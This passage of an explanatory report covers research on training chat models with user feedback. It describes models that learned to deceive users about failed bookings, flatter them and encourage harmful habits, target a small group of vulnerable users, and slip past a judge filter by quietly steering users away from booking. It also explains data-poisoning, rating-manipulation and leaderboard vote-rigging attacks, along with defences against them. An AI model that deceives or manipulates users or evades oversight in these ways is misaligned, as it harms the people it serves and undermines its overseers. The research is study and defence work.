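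Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings in three of the four settings. GPT-4o mini supplied them in the fourth, on advice about actions, where the researchers found Llama too unrealistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and the researchers never used one twice in the same run. They trained until the ratings levelled off and evaluated the version with the highest average rating, which is the one a company would probably release.

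| Setting | What the user wants | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encouraged the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Claimed success, hid the error or discouraged the booking |
| Advice on actions | Advice on whether to try something risky for the first time | Played down the risks |
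| Politics | An opinion on a political question | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some poor advice about risky actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model told her that this was only borrowing against her future winnings.

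The setting about actions also simulated whether users acted on the model's replies and how it went. A stressed user might ask whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely the user was to try it after reading the reply, and the software then decided at random, with that probability, whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

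### Failures that please the user

In the booking setting, the user saw the model's messages but not its attempts to use the booking tool. The user usually gave a low rating when the model admitted that the tool had failed, but was pleased when it claimed that the booking had succeeded, so training made false confirmations more common. In some other replies, the model carried on as though nothing had happened and asked for more details, and in others it questioned the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

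A real traveller would eventually discover that the booking had failed, but perhaps only at the airport, long after rating the conversation. Suppose 5% of bookings fail, and an honest model gets a thumbs-up in 80% of ratings when a booking succeeds and 10% when it fails. Its overall rate is then 76.5%. A model that confirms every booking, including the failed ones, gets 80%. An A/B test would show a gain of 3.5 percentage points for the second model, although it falsely tells one customer in twenty that they have a booking.

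The company could catch this particular fault because its logs record the error. Software could compare the tool's result with what the model told the user and penalize any mismatch, whatever rating the user gave.

### Why the model singled out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour. This is least realistic in the therapy setting, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group wanted the chatbot to approve of their harmful habits, and the other wanted it to discourage them. The model also received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes described users in the first group as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and those in the second as independent.

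Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The vulnerable users received about as much harmful advice as they did when they made up a larger share of users.

A simple invented payoff shows why. Suppose 98% of users give +1 for good conduct and −1 for harmful conduct, while 2% do the reverse:

| Policy | Average reward |
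|---|---|
| Always harmful | −0.98 + 0.02 = −0.96 |
| Always good | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Harmful only to the 2% | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1 |

A model that behaves well towards everyone already earns almost the maximum reward, but training still favours any change that raises it. Only a model that treats the two groups differently can earn the last 0.04.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't remove this incentive. When reward is combined with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy depends on the scores of the possible replies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't matter whether the harmful reply scores higher for one user in fifty or for all of them. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a two-point advantage multiplies the probability of the harmful reply relative to the good one by about 485 million.

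In practice, the model also needs enough examples to learn the difference. In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples therefore matters more than their share of the data. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. Two percent of 5,000 rated conversations is only 100, but 2% of 10 million is 200,000.

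### How clear the clues must be

The model must also be able to recognise the vulnerable users. With the rewards above, harmful conduct increases the expected reward only if the probability that the user belongs to the 2% is above one half. There are 49 other users for each vulnerable one, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the others to raise that probability above one half.

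The researchers tested different clues with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" initially made the model more careful.

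Withholding the notes didn't prevent targeting. When the user's first message gave only subtle clues, the model struggled to tell vulnerable users from others in one exchange but did so easily in two. When the opening messages were identical and the user's next message was the only clue, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

Targeting this inaccurate would bring more reward than consistently good conduct when the groups are equal in size, but less when vulnerable users are rare. With the invented payoffs and equal groups, the average reward is 0.55 for targeting with those error rates and 0 for good conduct. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, the averages are 0.60 and 0.96. The result with 2% vulnerable users therefore depends on the fairly clear clues in the notes. A real product might provide clues just as clear through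 long conversations or stored memories.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The information that lets a chat model adapt to individual users also lets it learn which of them will reward bad advice.

### How the model justified its advice

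The researchers also asked a version trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. Its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the reasoning stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the person, yet only one reply in 20 advised against the drug. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

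This written reasoning may not reflect the calculations that produced the reply, and the prompt repeatedly pressed the model to explain its goals, so it isn't good evidence of an intention to manipulate. But the reasoning changed to support the replies even though training had rewarded only the replies, which suggests that a company can't rely on written reasoning to correct the behaviour.

### Adding safety data

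As a possible remedy, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round of training, using two public datasets of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the model still learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The additional safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relied on those scores would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked. Ordinary safety examples don't contain the clues that identified vulnerable users, so a model can learn to behave well on those examples without changing how it treats vulnerable users.

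### Filtering with a judge model

The other remedy used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, even if users had liked them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried adding the rejected conversations to the negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting and none solved the problem.

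In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned to produce them anyway. Suppose the judge scores harm from 0 to 10 and removes everything above 3. Among the conversations that remain, vulnerable users give higher ratings to replies with a harm score of 3 than to those with a score of 1. Training on these ratings makes replies more encouraging, and the next version produces some that score 4 or 5. The judge removes those, but the more encouraging replies still have higher ratings in the remaining data. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation.

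Discarding those conversations also meant that the model was not penalized for them, as with Cursor's broken tool calls. Training on the discarded conversations as negative examples, the equivalent of Cursor's fix, helped in some settings but did not reliably solve the problem.

In the booking setting, the researchers told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding one was deceptive. Filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer people away from booking. It might suggest different dates or another destination without mentioning that the tool had failed. Each suggestion could be reasonable by itself, so the judge often let it through. Users would also be less likely to discover this than a missing reservation.

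A judge that catches only the obvious forms of harmful behaviour can therefore make that behaviour harder to detect. To catch the steering, it would have to check whether the reply told the user the one fact they needed, that the booking had failed.

### Why the standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user includes a guess. The second measures whether the model's comments on arguments, poems and maths solutions become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity test checks for offensive language in the model's completions of unfinished sentences.

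Even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behaviour, the test scores often barely changed. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, they were indistinguishable from the scores before training. None of the tests involves a dependent person asking for approval of a gambling habit, and a model can encourage gambling in polite language.

The harmful behaviour extended beyond the topics used in training. For example, the model trained to advise on actions also falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded. The tests missed the change because they didn't reproduce the conditions that triggered it.

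A reader of the researchers' post asked whether the tests would work if they included the notes about vulnerable users. The researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity, and thought a company could afford to run such tests on every user's stored memories. They doubted that the tests would catch everything, because their judge had also missed some harmful behaviour.

A more representative test would still need many conversations. Suppose the model harms 2% of users, but only on a subject that comes up in 1% of conversations. The harmful behaviour then appears in one conversation in 5,000. A company would have to sample about 15,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and it would still have to recognise the example as harmful.

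### Objections to the experiment

The simulated users rewarded harmful advice because the researchers instructed them to. In the overspending conversations, for example, the researchers told the rating model that vulnerable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such advice.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of users to rate harmful responses highly. Users may do this because they like having their views confirmed, give a rating before the harm appears, or fail to see what the model has done. Repeatedly releasing a model to collect real ratings in these settings would also have been expensive and possibly unethical.

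The settings were contrived too. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took risky actions had good experiences. The booking model's instructions also said that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. This made concealment easy for the model to discover, although they also prohibited giving ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They wanted to see whether manipulation could emerge, and did not try to estimate how often it would in a real product.

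The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased substantially in all of them, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of Llama. The researchers regard the Gemma results as a lower bound because they had spent less time tuning the training for these models. But even the largest Gemma model is far smaller and less capable than the leading models of 2026.

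The training method seems to matter less. In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained to imitate the best-rated conversations learned similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their attempt to train over conversations of up to ten steps didn't confirm this, because training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

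These replies support the conclusion that training on user ratings can produce targeted harm if some users reward harmful advice and the model can recognise those users. Determining whether a commercial product meets those conditions requires evidence from real people.

### Evidence from real people

The researchers relied partly on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment in which people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The model either answered questions about long passages of text or wrote computer programs. After ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

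This result supports the claim that training for approval can teach a model to mislead real people. Williams and colleagues argue that the experiment probably understates the danger of user feedback, since evaluators are harder to target than users. But the evaluators were short of time and judged only correctness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people reward models for encouraging their harmful habits.

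The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to addressing that question. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a user facing several crises at once. The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average conversation.

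The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. These people resemble the travellers who don't yet know that their booking failed. The share was well below average when people had acted against their own values on the model's advice, often because they regretted sending a message it had written.

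Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it may have reflected something else the model did well. The study also can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. And a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward bad advice, so the figure of one in 300 is not an estimate of how many users a model could manipulate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a conventional reward model would counteract users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that undermine the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but using it to select replies did not change the share of harmful ones much. If this holds more widely, training a chat model on such scores as well as thumbs-up ratings would do little to prevent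 this kind of harm.

Williams and colleagues also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. This doesn't show that the training was responsible, since companion apps may attract more vulnerable people and their characters may behave differently for other reasons. But the overlap deserves attention because Meta's heart-trained models also made some of their largest gains in companionship and relationship support.

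Later experiments have examined related risks without repeating this one on real users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment in models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Some of the decisions had real stakes. A company could take the same measurements before and after training a model on user feedback.

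### Delayed ratings and replayed conversations

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a newer defence, in which evaluators rate the model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if they followed it. In the booking example, the user would find out about the missing reservation before giving a thumbs up or down. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were more useful than those trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

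The method depends on simulating far enough into the future. In the setting about actions, users reported back after taking a risk, but they had enjoyed themselves, so their delayed ratings rewarded the bad advice. Someone who tries online gambling may enjoy the first evening and lose their savings months later. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may fail when consequences take a long time to appear.

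Another defence is to make tests more like actual use. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the manipulation experiment, later worked on such a method at OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has begun to use this method alongside its other safety checks.

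Tests that replay real conversations can include the kinds of users and situations that a quiz leaves out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, this method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common in 92% of tests with GPT-5 models. That figure is for unwanted behaviour in general, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect manipulation of a small group of users.

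To find such a group, a company would have to compare results for different kinds of users, not only the average. It would also have to preserve the clues that the model could use to recognise these users. If removing identifying details also removed stored notes about a person's dependence on the chatbot, a model like the one in the experiment could pass the replay and still treat that person badly after release.

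## How users and bots can corrupt the feedback

Users can also manipulate a chat model through feedback poisoning, which means submitting misleading ratings or conversations to change the model's answers to other people.

### Tay and BlenderBot

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter as a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company had built filters and stress-tested the bot, and it expected Tay to improve by talking to more people. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In an apology preserved by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability.

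The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that Tay had then added them to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases on request, the attack involved no learning. Tay is therefore a clear example of a hostile crowd but weak evidence that a crowd can corrupt a model's training.

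Meta expected hostile users when it opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) said that learning from the public would require methods that could withstand them. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* later counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) were adversarial. The average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were usually enough. The count therefore includes conversations in which people were only testing the bot's limits, and probably some in which they were discussing a sensitive subject.

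People who are rude to a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Likes from the adversarial conversations were a weaker sign of quality than likes from the other conversations, but they were still informative. In the adversarial conversations, independent crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked and 76.6% of those that users hadn't rated. In the other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%.

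### Looking for hostile raters

To remove misleading ratings, the BlenderBot team used a method from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The software divides the ratings into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and predicts the ratings in the part left out. It repeats this until it has a prediction for every rating. If a user's ratings disagree with the predictions too often, it discards everything that user submitted.

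Ju and colleagues tested this and other filters on simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Each experiment used only 200 messages from about 20 users. The table shows how often a classifier trained on the remaining labels was wrong about new messages.

| Who supplied the labels | No filter | Remove suspicious labels | Remove suspicious users | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
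| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Half label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Half submit only disguised unsafe messages and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

Removing users entirely worked no better than removing individual labels, but doing both worked well against most kinds of hostile user. Filtering backfired in the last row because nobody had correctly labelled any of the disguised messages, so the classifier could not learn that the labels were wrong.

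On real BlenderBot ratings, removing suspicious users raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples, although it had an advantage because crowdworkers also supplied the test's correct answers. Combining user ratings with crowdworkers' labels gave the best results. Evaluators judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. Removing suspicious users can explain only a small part of that gain.

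### An attack that uses only prompts and ratings

An ordinary user of a chat model controls their prompts and ratings, but can't write the model's replies or edit the training data, as attackers could in most earlier research on poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025, revised April 2026) tests whether this limited control is enough to change what a model tells everyone else. The attacker leads the model to produce a false or harmful reply some of the time, then gives that reply a good rating. If the company trains on such ratings, the model may give similar replies to people who ask ordinary questions.

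The researchers ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on another model of about the same size. They simulated the logs an attacker would leave. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. They trained the model with KTO and tried to plant three kinds of content: facts about imaginary things (such as a made-up African animal), false financial news, and code that skips a standard security check.

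They first measured what an attacker could achieve with direct access to the training data. After training on that data, the model gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on ratings can therefore change what a model states as fact as well as its style. But these figures are an upper limit, because ordinary users don't have that access.

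The results for an attacker with only prompts and ratings were weaker:

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary things | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Almost no effect at this scale |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Almost no effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the planted answer half the time. At 51% and 53%, the model was about equally likely to choose either answer. It also often got financial news questions wrong before anyone attacked it, choosing the planted answer 34% of the time.

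The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to normal use. Even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model returned to its original answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model favour a behaviour it is already capable of than replace a learned fact with an invented one.

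The training method also mattered. With DPO instead of KTO, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions about imaginary things and 5% on open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to the KTO results, but both figures are far below 51% or 65%.

### Whether a large product dilutes the attack

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This matters for a company with millions of raters, because an attacker there would rarely supply 10% of the training data.

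*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows that attackers who can write training examples can use as few as 100 poisoned ones to make models misjudge texts that contain a chosen name. Larger models were often easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million.

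Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest experiments, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents to the training data that were designed to make the models write gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models in separate tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

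These attackers had two advantages that a rater lacks. They wrote the poisoned text themselves, and in the largest experiments they tied it to a phrase that was unlikely to appear in clean documents, so other data didn't contradict it. In Hillel's experiments, most of the ordinary ratings were also about other subjects, so few could contradict the attacker's. But many users of a real product ask about the stock market, and some of them would give a false report a thumbs-down. An attack would be easier on an obscure subject, such as a small company or a rare medicine, because fewer users would ask about it.

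Poisoned ratings also have to reach the training set. If a company collects 10 million ratings and trains on a random 100,000, an attacker who submits 200 can expect only two to be included, and would need to submit 20,000 to get 200 included. But companies don't always sample at random. When Meta's researchers oversampled replies with hearts, a reply with a heart became about 111 times as likely to enter the training set as one without, whether or not the heart was sincerely given.

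If a company also rewards its commercial model for accuracy and safety, those scores could outweigh a few hundred hostile ratings. But OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o flattered users even though its training combined several reward signals, so adding signals doesn't guarantee protection.

Hillel and colleagues couldn't test companies' private safeguards. GPT-5 produced the planted content in 43% of attempts when they prompted it in the same way, but they didn't train it on the resulting ratings. Their study shows that the attack can work on small models trained directly on unfiltered ratings, but not how many ratings an attacker would need to change ChatGPT, or whether any number would be enough.

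Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened some of their attacks. A company that keeps collecting honest feedback might undo an attack in the same way, unless the attacker keeps submitting ratings too.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Bots can submit far more ratings than one person, and some organisations have a commercial reason to use them. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, and AI developers value a high position because it is good publicity.

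Voting-based leaderboards hide models' names to keep people from favouring a particular model, but models have recognisable styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simple classifiers that used word counts to identify whether a target model had written a reply, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. An attacker could therefore vote for the target whenever it appeared.

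The researchers simulated this attack with about 1.7 million real votes from the site. Moving a top-five model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of eight cases and 3,125 in the hardest. Lower-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. Finding the target took much more effort than voting for it. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place required 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to cast them.

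Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. An attacker can help model A even when it isn't one of the two models on screen, because A can overtake model B if B loses votes to some third model. In idealised simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker rigged votes only when the model being promoted was on screen.

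Both teams warned Chatbot Arena's operators in 2024 and ran their attacks offline. At the time, the operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking, and the site already had bot detection and limits on use. The studies therefore measure how easily someone could rig the votes but don't show how often this happens.

The same motive could exist in a chat product. A retailer might want the model to recommend its goods, or a political group might want it to repeat a claim. Unlike the attacker on Chatbot Arena, they wouldn't have to work out which model wrote a reply, because the product normally identifies it. But they couldn't watch a public ranking to see whether their votes had any effect.

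### Raising the cost of an attack

The authors of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimate the cost of rigging the ranking with a simple formula:

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

N is the number of prompts or votes the attacker needs, m is the number each account may submit, and the last term is the one-off cost of building a classifier to recognise the target. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is roughly the classifier's $440 cost.

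Defenders can make accounts harder to obtain by requiring a phone number, or make each action harder to automate with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. They can also lower the limit per account. If the limit is 100 prompts, an attacker who needs 206,000 prompts must obtain 2,060 accounts. Account limits offer less protection against feedback poisoning, because Hillel's attack used only 200 poisoned examples. With a limit of five ratings per account, 40 accounts would be enough.

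These measures also burden honest people. The researchers suggest that the limit could be the median number of prompts per user, but about half of honest users submit more than that. People may also behave differently once they have to log in. For example, they might stop asking about embarrassing subjects. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result, could further reduce each user's influence, but not that of a large group acting together.

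### Detecting unusual votes

A site can look for accounts that vote strangely instead of limiting everyone. One test compares an account's votes with those of typical users and flags the account if an honest person would be very unlikely to vote that way. This catches attackers who vote at random whenever their target is absent. It misses those who follow the public ranking in those votes, because they look like typical users. The site can catch some of them by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for accounts that copy its errors, but this makes the ranking less accurate for everyone.

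Min and colleagues tested several filters against their own attack. When attackers mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The researchers also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted past results, but an attacker could still raise a model by six or seven places under the strictest setting.

That setting discarded any vote against a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was above 70%. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of honest votes. The filter would remove every vote for B, a quarter of the honest votes, and B would appear never to win. If B's developer then improved B, the filter would also discard the first votes that showed the improvement.

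A chat company that filters ratings by comparing them with old ones faces the same problem. After a bad update, honest complaints about replies that users used to like would look suspicious, so the company would be most likely to discard them when it needed them.

### Agreement between users and checks of facts

A company could train on a claim or coding habit only if several independent users support it. This would stop one person from planting a fact through hundreds of conversations, but groups can get around it by coordinating, as Tay's attackers did. To check that accounts are independent, the company would have to compare their devices, payment details or activity, which means collecting more information about everyone. The rule would also exclude honest feedback on subjects that few people ask about.

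Checking the content of replies avoids some of these difficulties, because the result doesn't depend on how many accounts approved them. A company can check the factual claims in well-rated replies before it trains on them, and run software that looks for known security faults in code. General tests are poor at catching such problems, since Hillel's poisoned models did about as well on the test of general knowledge as they had before the poisoning.

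But if the checker relies on last year's information, it may treat a thumbs-up for a correct report of yesterday's news as an attack. Checks before release are also limited, because a company can test a new model on well-known facts but can't anticipate every false claim that someone might plant. Wan and colleagues also found that filtering suspicious examples gave only moderate protection and made models less accurate on ordinary tasks.

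### Honest users who look like attackers

Filters that remove users who often disagree with a classifier can also remove people whose experience of the product is unusual. Suppose 1,000 users each rate ten replies. Of these users, 950 speak the standard language and dislike one reply in ten, while 50 speak a dialect that the model handles badly and dislike six in ten. The classifier predicts approval of nearly every reply. If the company discards users who disagree with it more than half the time, it loses all 500 ratings from the dialect speakers. Measured approval rises from 87.5% to 90%, and the training data for the next reward model contains no evidence that the dialect is a problem.

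This doesn't happen if the classifier can recognise the dialect and has been trained on enough complaints from its speakers to predict further ones. The risk is therefore greatest for small groups and new problems.

Ju and colleagues found signs of this problem even without a minority group. When every simulated user was honest, removing suspicious users raised the error rate from 4% to 6%, because the filter threw away good labels. When half the users reversed most of their labels, only 54% of the examples that the most accurate method removed were hostile.

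The distributionally robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues tested gives extra weight to examples that a filter against hostile users may discard. Both methods pick out ratings that don't fit the usual pattern, but such ratings can come from honest users as well as from people who are lying.

Before discarding unusual ratings, a company could ask people with relevant knowledge to review a sample. Dialect speakers could confirm that the model had misunderstood a phrase, and a programmer could see that a highly rated piece of code was unsafe. The company could give the ratings less weight until the review was finished, which would delay honest complaints rather than lose them. Ju and colleagues suggest that trusted users might help judge suspicious behaviour, as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. However, Wikipedia's articles are public, while reviewers of chat ratings would often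 have to read other people's private conversations.

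## Legal and contractual limits on keeping conversation logs

A company can check suspicious ratings, or learn from honest ones, only while it still has the conversations they belong to. Its own terms, users' settings and data-protection law all limit how long it may keep those conversations. Litigation can force it to keep them longer. In 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

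### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train its models. The Times and other publishers with similar lawsuits also wanted to use chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work in its answers. In January 2025 they asked Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. She declined to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether the company could set deleted chats apart or anonymise them. OpenAI replied that users had asked for these deletions and that many privacy laws gave them the right to do so.

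On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would set such logs aside without an order. The order covered only future deletions.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people with ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's replies.

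OpenAI's terms promise to remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Complying with the order therefore didn't breach the terms, but the exception could let OpenAI keep deleted chats for months. OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" in a formal objection (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025) and argued that it disregarded users' privacy decisions.

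District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he was right, the remaining chats would understate how often users did this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. Their share falls from 2% to 1.1% in the surviving logs, although ChatGPT's behaviour hasn't changed.

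The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named, wherever those users were.

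OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open the remaining data, which dates from April to September 2025, and only to meet legal obligations. The order therefore required OpenAI to keep logs longer but gave it no additional training data.

### The sample of 20 million chats

In a separate dispute, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million. It then resisted handing over all 20 million and wanted to search them and produce only the relevant conversations.

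On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. In her view, that step and an existing order restricting the use of evidence gave users enough protection. She also cited a copyright case in which another judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over an entire sample of 5 million records. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

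Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports what each side said outside court. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that private conversations should not become "collateral" in a dispute about online content. A spokesperson for the Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk. Removing names makes people harder to identify, but they can still be identifiable from details they mention, such as a rare illness and a small town.

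Removing too much information can also make logs less useful. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the court calls the Times and the other publishers, write that an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in the sample OpenAI first delivered in December 2025. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. A company that trains on redacted feedback faces the same difficulty, because a reward model can't learn whether a cover letter suited a job if the details of the job are redacted.

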